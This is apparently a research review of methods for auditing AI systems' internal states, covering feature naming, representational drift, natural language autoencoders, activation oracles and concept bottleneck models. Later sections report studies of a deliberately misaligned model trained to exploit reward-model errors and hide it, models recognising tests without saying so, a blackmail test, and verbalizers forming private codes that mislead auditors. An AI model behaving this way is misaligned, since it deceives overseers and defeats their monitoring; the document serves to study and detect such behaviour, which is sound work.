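For each feature, DECODE shows 20 activating examples from the whole range of activation strengths, names from three explainers, and three scores for each name. The expert first looks for pairs of similar features that divide one concept arbitrarily. Next, the expert decides whether the names fit each remaining feature. If they don't, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a surface pattern, missed a context, or had no coherent pattern to find.

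At each step, a classifier learns from the expert's judgements. It uses only a short numerical profile, not the examples or the names. For a single feature, the profile covers its scores, how much the explainers agree and how the feature activates. DECODE first recommends typical cases for the expert to judge, then cases near the classifier's decision boundary, and finally cases where two other classifiers disagree with it. Once the predictions settle, the expert lets the classifier label everything else.

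Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements in 112 to 132 minutes. They took 45 to 56 seconds on average to decide whether the names fitted a feature. At this rate, with classifiers labelling the rest, three experts could cover ten million states in about 3,800 hours between them, or just under two working years in total.

To test the labels, one of the study's authors spent about eight hours judging the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned to a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a second judge. The score is the average F1 over the five categories, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Random labels would score about 0.2 at most.

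| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A rule that uses only the scores | 0.36 |
| One expert: features judged by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert: features labelled by the classifier | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert: both together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

On these 233 features, the classifiers' labels were barely better than random. The labels are probably better on the rest, because DECODE sends experts the ambiguous cases, but this sample can't show how much better.

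This matters for the finding that 43–46% of the features have no coherent pattern, because the classifiers supplied nearly all of those labels. The experts assigned final categories to some features by hand, and they found no coherent pattern in only 18–24% of those. These features were not a random sample, so the true share could still be close to 45%. But the agreement between the three classifiers' totals is weaker evidence than three independent counts would be, because all three used the same kind of profile.

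Pooling the experts appears to help a lot mostly because it replaces the classifiers' labels with human ones. At least one person had judged each of the 233 features by hand, so pooling all three experts left no classifier labels. Across the three experts, these replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting added only 9, partly because just 33 features had judgements from more than one person. The pooled score of 0.62 is no higher than one expert's score on features judged by hand, and it does not cover the other 16,151 features.

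When experts judged the same features, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.48 and 0.66. They differed mainly in how clear a pattern had to be before they accepted a name. Kim and colleagues suggest recording such decisions in a shared codebook and sending only borderline features to more than one person.

One expert's judgements also show how machine-written names can influence people. This expert read the phrases the explainers had in common before looking at the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the names, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted them. The same expert reversed two other rejections in a similar way. The other two experts, who formed their own guess first, showed no such pattern. The reversals may have been correct, and three features are very little evidence, but the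 pattern fits the earlier advice to write down a guess first.

### Naming only what the case needs

An auditor investigating particular decisions doesn't need names for all of the model's states. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. In one task, the model had to complete sentences with the name of the listener, such as "Arthur" when Ruby says something to Arthur.

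They ran each sentence alongside an altered version and estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer:

S = Σ (Δa × W) · g

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two versions, W is the direction the feature adds to a later layer, and g is how quickly the score for the right answer changes with that layer's activations. The sum runs over the later layers. They kept the 100 largest contributions for each sentence and named only those features.

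| What to name and check | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcoder | 524,288 | $12,321 |
| Everything active on one sentence | 4,188 | $98 |
| The 100 largest contributions to one sentence | at most 100 | $2.35 |
| The largest contributions to all 2,000 sentences | 4,400 | $103 |

The figure in the last row is so low because the same features keep recurring. But the sentences came from a few templates, and a varied set of conversations would involve many more features.

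A hundred features also leave out most of what the model was doing. With only those features active, the transcoder reproduced about 35% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with about 76% when 800 were active. Cutting down to 50 removed a feature that responds to the "and" between two people's names and probably helps the model keep track of who is in the sentence.

For a brain-like AGI, a plan of 3,000 nodes would cost about $70 to name and check at the same price, and a person could review the names in 50 hours. Later plans that reused some of those nodes would cost less. However, states for rare situations would stay unnamed until those situations arose, so auditors would have to include rare and staged cases.

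Some features can be named without a language model. EleutherAI looked for features where 20 or fewer different tokens account for the top 80% of activations. It then put each of those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the feature still responded. If it did, a program could name the feature after its tokens. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test.

Grouping states gives an auditor fewer names to read at first. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) linked features whose activating inputs overlap in two small Pythia models, forming a hierarchy from broad features to narrow ones. Chains of links from about 50 broad features reached 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. An auditor could start from the broad names and open only the branches that seem relevant.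 But some of the broadest features respond to things like the boundaries between bytes, and their names would be a poor guide to the narrower features beneath them. A group's name is therefore more useful for finding its members than for replacing their names.

People can also concentrate on states where several explainers disagree. If they disagree about 5% of ten million states, reviewing those at a minute each would still take one person more than four working years, so it makes sense to start with the states that have the largest effects on decisions. Explainers can also agree on a wrong name. One of the DECODE experts proposed also showing people a random sample of the cases that the classifier labels with confidence, which would catch some shared mistakes and give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

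### The links need reading too

Even with ten million correct names, people would still have to read Byrnes's billion links, which would take more than 8,000 working years at a minute each. Machines could write a short description of every link for about $200,000 at the lowest price in the table, assuming that describing a link takes no more tokens than describing a state.

A link between two states can be ambiguous even when both have names. If state 17 has a strong link to "slow down", the robot may brake because of the figure in the frame, or a narrow corridor may usually produce both states. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment like the one in which the engineers forced state 17 on.

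Two states can also have a joint effect that neither has alone. Chen and colleagues measure this as

synergy = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

If each state alone raises the score for an answer by 0.1 and the two together raise it by 0.5, the synergy is 0.3. An auditor who reads the two names separately would underestimate their combined effect.

Reading links selectively saves even more work than reading states selectively. If the billion links were spread at random, a plan of 3,000 nodes would contain only about 90 of them. The nodes in a real plan are more closely related, so it would contain more links, but still far fewer than a billion.

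### A world model that keeps learning

All these estimates treat the world model as finished. Byrnes objects that a useful AGI would have to keep learning, so its developers would repeatedly have to stop it to update the names while a rival ran 100,000 copies at full speed.

A system that edits its world model five times a second makes 300 edits in the minute a person needs to check one name, and 432,000 edits a day. If each edit changed the meaning of one randomly chosen node, about 4% of the ten million names would need rechecking after a day and 63% after 23 days.

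Most edits would probably leave the names correct. For example, raising the strength of the link between a tyre and a hubcap from 0.162 to 0.163 makes neither name wrong. Forch also expects a system to learn most of its world model before it acts in the real world. If so, people could name the states before the system starts work. The upkeep would then depend on how often later learning changes what a state stands for.

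In language models, most of this change happens early. Stecher and colleagues trained separate autoencoders at seven points in the training of the two Pythia models and matched features by the inputs that activated them. New features appeared about 40 times faster during the first 1% of training than afterwards. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of features active on the most varied inputs at that point survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter active on the least varied inputs.

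These survival rates are probably too low, since two autoencoders can find different features even in an unchanged model. But the study tracked only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens. Most autoencoder features are active far less often, and an auditor may care most about the rarer ones.

The study also found that the inputs that activate a feature settle long before the direction the feature adds to the model's activations. For about 50 long-lasting features, the activating inputs after 1% of training were already much the same as at the end, but the directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Replacing the final directions with the early ones in the finished model damaged its predictions about as much as removing the features. A name for what activates a state may therefore stay correct while the name for its effects becomes wrong.

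Even a little further training can change which features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples per task. The model's activations changed little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 before and after training. But when Chopra passed both sets of activations through the original autoencoder, the similarity between the feature activations fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer.

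The two results are compatible. If two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.96, one has a component at right angles to the other that is 28% of its own length, which is enough to switch weak features on or off. The training also disturbed features that had no obvious connection to the task, so developers can't assume that only the names related to new training need checking. But a change in a feature's activity doesn't prove that its name is wrong. A feature for legal disclaimers may simply be active more often after a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

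Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested whether developers can repair an old autoencoder by training it further. They trained two language models for five generations, each time only on text the previous generation produced, and compared them with copies trained on ordinary text. The original autoencoders fitted the models worse with each generation. In Gemma 2 2B, the early layer stayed fairly stable while the late layer changed most.

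Further training of the autoencoders restored most of their accuracy in rebuilding the activations. But in Pythia 160M, detectors limited to the one or few most useful features still did worse than in the comparison model, while detectors that used all the features did almost as well. The information was still there but spread over more features. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind.

This can happen because the features can mix while the space they cover stays the same, as size and brightness mixed in the disc example. An updated autoencoder can therefore pass its usual accuracy test even though feature 6510 no longer matches its name. Training only on a model's own output is an extreme case, so ordinary updates should cause less change.

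### Drift in the brain

In a brain-like AGI, names might also go out of date even when the system learns nothing new. Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* for gradual changes in what neurons respond to while the task and the animal's behaviour stay the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues with mice that had already mastered a T-shaped maze. Neurons in the parietal cortex slowly changed which places they responded to most, and detectors trained on one day's recordings did worse on recordings from more distant days. A neuron named "left turn" could have needed a new name within weeks.

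Neural responses drift more in some parts of the brain than in others. According to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, responses to the orientation of lines and to learned movements are quite stable, whereas responses to odours drift unless the animal smells them often. If the same holds for an AGI, states close to simple features of the input and states that the system uses constantly may need fewer checks.

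The population as a whole can remain readable while its neurons' responses change. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses the theory that drift mostly happens in directions that carry no information about the task. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* notes that, within single regions, drift looks like a rotation of the whole pattern of activity. A rotation changes every neuron's response but keeps the distances between patterns, so two places that produced similar patterns before still do afterwards.

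Where single units drift, engineers may do better to name patterns of activity. If a list of activations x has become Qx, where Q is a rotation, they can estimate Q by showing the system the same inputs before and after the drift. They can then apply Q to each named direction and keep its name.

Brain drift may not carry over to an AGI. Its developers might give each node a fixed address in memory, and some of the causes of drift may be biological details that they don't need to copy. A single neuron is also not a node in Byrnes's world model, which might correspond to a pattern across many neurons.

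### Finding the names that need rechecking

Engineers can look for changed states without renaming everything by running the same inputs through the system after each period of learning and comparing each state's old and new activations. Stecher and colleagues treat two features as the same if their activations on a fixed sample have a correlation of at least 0.5. An audit should probably be stricter, because a name can become inaccurate long before the correlation falls to 0.5.

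Suppose the robot spends a month delivering to a furniture showroom. State 17 used to be active on 100 of the engineers' 1,000 frames (all numbers here are invented). It is now active on 90, including 60 of the original 100. The overlap is 60/(100 + 90 − 60) = 0.46, low enough to flag the name. The engineers look at the 30 new frames, see coat stands in alcoves, and change "framed figure" to "upright shape inside a frame".

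For ten million states and 1,000 frames, this comparison involves ten billion activations, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. No language model is needed until a state is flagged.

Some differences in activations between runs are noise. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* distinguishes fluctuations that return to an average from changes that accumulate over days to weeks. Engineers can make the same distinction by running the frames twice on one day to see how much the activations normally vary. They can then check whether the differences grow with more days between runs.

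A fixed set of frames can't reveal changes in states that it never activates, so for important states the log should store a few activating examples and near misses with each name for a program to rerun. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists other signs of drift that engineers could look for, such as units that fall silent or become active, and a fixed detector that gradually stops working. For example, if a detector for "person in a doorway" was trained in March and never updated, a fall in its accuracy in April would be an early warning. These checks don't cover a state's effects, so engineers would also have to repeat tests such as forcing state 17 on and watching whether the robot brakes.

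Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer some guidance on which states to check first. They analyse a simple model that learns one task and then another. While it learns the second task, the average change in the direction φᵢ of feature i is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ Cᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the size of each learning step and w is the direction that the model reads to produce its answer. Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j, γⱼ is how strongly the answer relies on feature j, and βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the right answer. If feature i is never active in the new task, βᵢ and every Cᵢⱼ are zero, so the feature's direction stays the same. The largest changes occur when a feature should count toward an answer in one task and against it in the other.

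By this reasoning, engineers should first recheck states that were active during recent learning, especially those with a new role. Inactive states are a lower priority but aren't safe to ignore, because some training methods shrink unused features, and in a deep network a change in an early layer can alter the inputs to a later state that is otherwise unchanged.

Developers can also compare two versions of a system by training a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this method to sort a language model's features into those that emerge, persist or vanish between two points in training. Features that persist can keep their names, subject to spot checks, and the explainer can start with the new ones.

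Another approach is to limit how much a model's features change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalizes an image model during further training when it starts using new features or stops using old ones. The model kept more of its original features than it did with an ordinary limit on change, and adapted mainly by giving more weight to the features that mattered for the task. This suits a model that needs to get better at using concepts it already has, but the penalty could not apply to everything an AGI learns if the AGI has to learn new concepts.

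Suppose the checks flag 1% of ten million names every day. Renaming and checking those 100,000 states would cost $2,350 a day at the price Chen and colleagues paid. Reviewing them by hand would take about 200 people a full day. If a firm ran 100,000 copies that each learned separately, their world models would diverge, and keeping a separate set of names current for each copy would cost $235 million a day in total. The firm could avoid this by collecting what the copies learned into one shared model and auditing that model before each update. But the copies would then have to wait for the update before using anything new, while a rival that skipped the audit could let its copies use what they learned immediately.

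## Alternatives to naming states one at a time

A firm that names the states of a learning system has to write the names, test them and keep replacing them. It could avoid some of this work by translating what the system is doing at a given moment into text, without a dictionary of named states. Or it could train the system so that its states have names from the start.

### From activations to text and back

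The most developed way to translate activations is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic to study the company's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, it converts a model's activations into another form and then tries to rebuild them from that form, but it uses a few short passages of English instead of a list of features.

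Two language models do this, and both start as copies of the model under study. Suppose h is the list of activations at one token, taken from one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The *verbalizer* gets a prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder, and the software puts h where the placeholder's own numbers would go. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text, less than 500 tokens in all. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off after the chosen layer, reads only this text and produces a new list ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two lists:

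L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it generates several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes it more likely to generate the kind that led to a better reconstruction.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the lists, so a reconstructor that always produced h̄, whatever the text, would score 0. If always producing h̄ gave an average error of 0.5 and the real reconstructions gave an average error of 0.15 (invented figures), the FVE would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations.

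L does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty during the main training keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries.

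The descriptions have helped explain a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious hint. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data like this. An auditor with a list of named features might have found the same thing, but only if the list had a feature for "the user is really Russian".

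### True themes and false details

The descriptions also contain many confabulations, or specific false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract and check each description's claims about the input text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

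The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. This is surprising if a good reconstruction depends on a true description. Deleting a single true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this pattern if the reconstructor rewards text for being close to the right region of activation space, whether or not the text is true. Their hypothetical example is a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough for reconstruction. The second part, which is the one an auditor cares about, could then be wrong without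 making the reconstruction worse. The deletion test covered only claims about the input, so it can't show whether reconstruction favours true claims about the model's reasoning.

Two experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, support the argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a verbalizer whose warm start used entirely implausible statements. After the main training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as verbalizers with a sensible start, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. So a description's plausibility may come mostly from the warm start.

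*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a published verbalizer's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The change was noticeable for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain. The reconstructions held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but failed without the content words, so they seem to depend on the gist. Simple detectors also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist. The verbalizer may often invent details because the activations at the token being described no longer contain them.

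The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the information were hidden in odd word choices or in the order of the points, the reconstructor should have failed. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

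Dingeto did find such codes in small models, in all five runs with standard training. The texts were made by filling the blanks in a template, so the right description was always known. Suppose a verbalizer writes "umbrella" whenever a door is open. The reconstructor can learn to read "umbrella" as "open door", so both do well in training while the description misleads the auditor. Dingeto detected the codes by using a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With it, the share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Rewording the descriptions might miss a code like "umbrella", because a good paraphrase preserves the false claim, so it would be sensible to train a second reconstructor for any verbalizer used in an audit.

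The best evidence that descriptions can capture more than the topic comes from editing them. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model's second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

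That could have happened just because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers much more common, although the edit never mentioned them. The activations carried something about the reward that affected the answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could have been a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would affect all three in the same way.

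### Signs that a model recognises a test

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests them in staged situations where they could do harm. Good behaviour in these situations is less reassuring if the model recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also recognise one without saying so.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and another model judged whether any of them referred to a test. Its judgements agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They found signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also found them in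 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

These percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model represents a test, because a single match among 50 descriptions flags a transcript. If the descriptions were independent, a match rate of 0.6% would flag 26% of transcripts, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 5%. Comparing tests with ordinary use is more informative, because the same rule applies to both. The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of programming work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

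The researchers also rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell in all eleven tests, though some of the differences could be noise. The share also moved as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested.

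So the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that responds to artificial prompts or to a benchmark's format would change in the same way. On SWE-bench, one description counted as a sign of awareness only called the text consistent with the benchmark's format. The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, because a model could behave differently in response to a familiar format without any belief about tests. But to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test, an auditor needs to change the state experimentally and observe the behaviour.

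An auditor should also be careful with transcripts the method doesn't flag. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions mentioned them. The descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing game. Its training had included invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed errors and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents listed chocolate as something reward models prefer.

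The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. It succeeded if it worked out that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions for that answer and found phrases like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help; they included one for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's motive for adding it.

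The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had in effect been trained on the invented documents too. It might have recognised the chocolate and supplied the motive from that training, even if the motive was absent from the activations. Verbalizers for a later layer are evidence against this, because they often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, although they presumably had the same training to draw on. Earlier work had also failed to find features for the motive at that layer. The agent got a useful lead wherever the motive came from, but the source would matter to somebody who wanted to know what caused a particular answer.

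The result about layers also points to a difficulty for real audits. The researchers chose the layer where earlier work had already located the motive, but an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily pick the wrong one. With a success rate of 12–15%, a single failed investigation is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. If attempts were independent, an auditor would need about 20 for a 95% chance of at least one success, and would then have to tell the right report from the wrong ones.

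### Asking about activations directly

An auditor who already has a question could put it to a model that answers questions about activations. *LatentQA* introduced this task, which is also called LatentQA, and describes how to train a language model to do it. Researchers collect activations from conversations about which they know a relevant fact, such as a hidden instruction, and pair the activations with questions and answers about that fact. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that more varied training tasks made such models better at answering questions unlike those they had trained on. One of their models revealed the secret word in a game of Taboo, in which another model gave hints about the word without using it.

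These methods need examples with known answers, like the detectors an auditor trains for a chosen concept, but their output is a sentence. They are also easier to mislead than a verbalizer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. A verbalizer gets no question, so an unexpected mention of Russian is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to the wording of a question also moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction.

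Another difficulty, raised in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle can work out the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader would. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make this process explicit by having one model rebuild the source text and a separate model answer questions about it. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and auditors can inspect the rebuilt text. But auditors usually have the source text already, and they look inside a model to find what the text doesn't contain.

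One way to look beyond the text a model is processing is to describe only what has changed between two versions of the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions trained to play Taboo and gave the differences to a verbalizer. For most of the Taboo models, the description contained the secret word. After an update, this method could help an auditor find out what the system has learned since the last inspection.

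### Cost and reliability

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts much longer than this in full. For an AGI that consulted its world model five times a second, as Byrnes imagines, the descriptions would come to nine million tokens an hour. People would need other programs to search them, and those programs could miss things too.

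Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey also explains that the team has moved away from trying to understand networks' mechanisms completely, towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may catch less. The team's caution about the tools seems right given the evidence above. A description that mentions deception is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

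Translation removes the need to name every state, but the auditor then has to decide which sentences to believe. A sentence is in one way harder to check than a name. The name "framed figure" applies every time state 17 is active, so engineers can test it on hundreds of frames, whereas a sentence describes a single moment. Engineers can measure how often a verbalizer is right, but they can't tell from that rate whether a particular sentence is right.

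### Training a model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy for false descriptions is to change the model that the verbalizer reads. Simple detectors for chosen content train alongside the model, and the model's loss includes their errors:

total loss = language loss + w × detector loss

The weight w sets how much is sacrificed to keep the model readable. In the small template models, the content became fully readable, and new verbalizers described it correctly almost every time. In Pythia 160M, which was trained on real text, newly trained detectors could read the chosen content well, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44–46% of the time. Auditors could still check the verbalizer with the detectors, which scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without this training. The method works only for content chosen before training.

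The *concept bottleneck model* goes further by forcing every decision through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict a list of concepts from a picture, and then to predict the answer from the list alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a picture x of a bird, ĉ might contain values for wing colour and beak shape, and ŷ is the species. People name the concepts before training the model. They can also correct a wrong concept value and see how the answer changes, which tests the effect of that named concept.

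But a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the delivery robot decides when to brake using only the value of "person in a doorway", which runs from 0 to 1. Training might produce a value of 0.91 for people who are standing still and 0.97 for people who are walking towards the robot. The auditor correctly reads "person in a doorway" both times, but the part of the robot that brakes can also use the difference between the two values, which has no name. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem, called *leakage*, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

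Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but information can still leak. Twenty concepts that seldom matter have more than a million combinations of zeros and ones, which the model could use as a code. Rounding also tends to make the answers worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, the robot should brake harder for a person walking towards it, and if nobody included "walking", the leaked information was helping it do so. Engineers can look for leakage by replacing the predicted values with the correct labels. If the robot then brakes at the wrong times, it was probably relying on something besides the named concepts.

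### Steerling-8B

Any list of the concepts a language model needs is bound to be incomplete. The company Guide Labs therefore built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with room for both named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes three pathways through the model. One contains about 33,000 concepts that the model learned from labels, another contains about 100,000 that it discovered on its own, and the third, a residual, carries whatever remains.

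Guide Labs argues that tools like sparse autoencoders are applied too late, because they can divide up a finished network in infinitely many ways. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for unsupervised learning. Labels help, because a model that has to predict the label "large disc" will make mistakes if it replaces size with a mixture of size and brightness.

But the labels cover only a quarter of the concepts. Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at which words it promotes most, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for autoencoder features. Concepts named this way include British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. These names describe only the concepts' effects.

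Guide Labs compared labelled and discovered concepts using a coherence score calculated from the model's internal numbers. Most labelled concepts scored around 0.35–0.45 and most discovered ones around 0.20–0.30, with a lot of overlap. A language model also rated how crisp each concept was, based on its top words and label, and both groups mostly got 7 or 8 out of 10. These ratings suggest that the discovered concepts aren't just noise, but they don't test whether the names are accurate. For example, a list of British spellings looks equally crisp whether the concept is active on all British text or only on recipes. Discovered concepts therefore need the same tests as autoencoder features.

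The residual could matter more than either group. An auditor can mostly ignore it if it contributes little to the model's predictions. If it contributes a lot, the model can use it to carry information that the named concepts don't capture. A leaky bottleneck does this too, but it has only the decimal places of its concept values to work with, while the residual is a whole pathway. For each decision under investigation, an audit should measure how much of the result came through the residual and how switching it off changes the result.

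### Statements in place of numbered states

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed making an AI system's hidden variables statements in natural language. One variable could be "there is a person in the doorway", and the system would estimate the probability that it is true. Auditors would not need to name the variables, since each would already be a sentence. The proposal is part of Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. He and his colleagues set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

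A sentence can still be an arbitrary label. In the model of the robot with one range sensor, suppose we replace "state 1" with "the corridor is clear" and "state 2" with "something is in the way". The model would fit the sensor's log equally well if we swapped the two sentences, because the log doesn't depend on what the words mean.

The sentences get their meaning only if the system also has to predict things that people have said or checked. If parts of the log have notes such as "a trolley was in the way at 10:04", a model with the sentences swapped will predict the notes badly. The system also has to distinguish "somebody wrote that the corridor was clear" from "the corridor was clear", since people make mistakes and lie. Otherwise it could learn to predict what people would write, and its statements would be wrong whenever people are fooled.

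This is probably easier for statements about corridors than for statements that nobody has ever been able to check, which may be the ones a safety audit needs most. Bengio has to hope that a system that uses words correctly in millions of checkable statements will also use them correctly in the rest. Dingeto's private codes show that training can give a word a second use that no reader would guess, which is a reason for caution. But in Dingeto's experiments only one other network had to decode the words, whereas here the words would also have to fit a large body of human text.

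The network that estimates the probabilities would still have unnamed states. An auditor could see that the system gives "this drug is safe" a probability of 0.97, but not how it arrived at that number. Supporting statements would help if the estimate depends on them, which engineers can test by changing a supporting statement and checking whether the probability changes.

### A system that starts from cameras

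A brain-like AGI would make this harder, because its world model would begin with sights, sounds and movements. A natural language autoencoder works as well as it does partly because the verbalizer is a copy of a model that already writes English. A copy of a world model that had never learned language could not write at all. Engineers would have to connect a separate language model and warm-start it, most likely with captions of what the cameras showed.

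The captions would have the same fault as Byrnes's labelled videos. If the robot faces a wall while planning a route through the kitchen, the caption will mention the wall. Training to reduce the reconstruction error might help. The reconstructor could learn which activations go with the word "kitchen" from moments when the robot was in the kitchen. The verbalizer would then get a better reconstruction by writing "kitchen" while the robot faces the wall, even though no caption paired that word with that view. Nobody has tested this on a system that learned from cameras, and training doesn't always correct a bad start, as the verbalizer with the implausible warm start shows.

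Some of what the system knows may also be impossible to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can report only a privileged part of its internal activity, and that a much larger part is automatic processing. In a system that moves and deals with people, the automatic part would include the habits of Byrnes's charming salesperson. A verbalizer might describe the salesperson's plan for the meeting quite well but omit habits that help close the sale, such as smiling.

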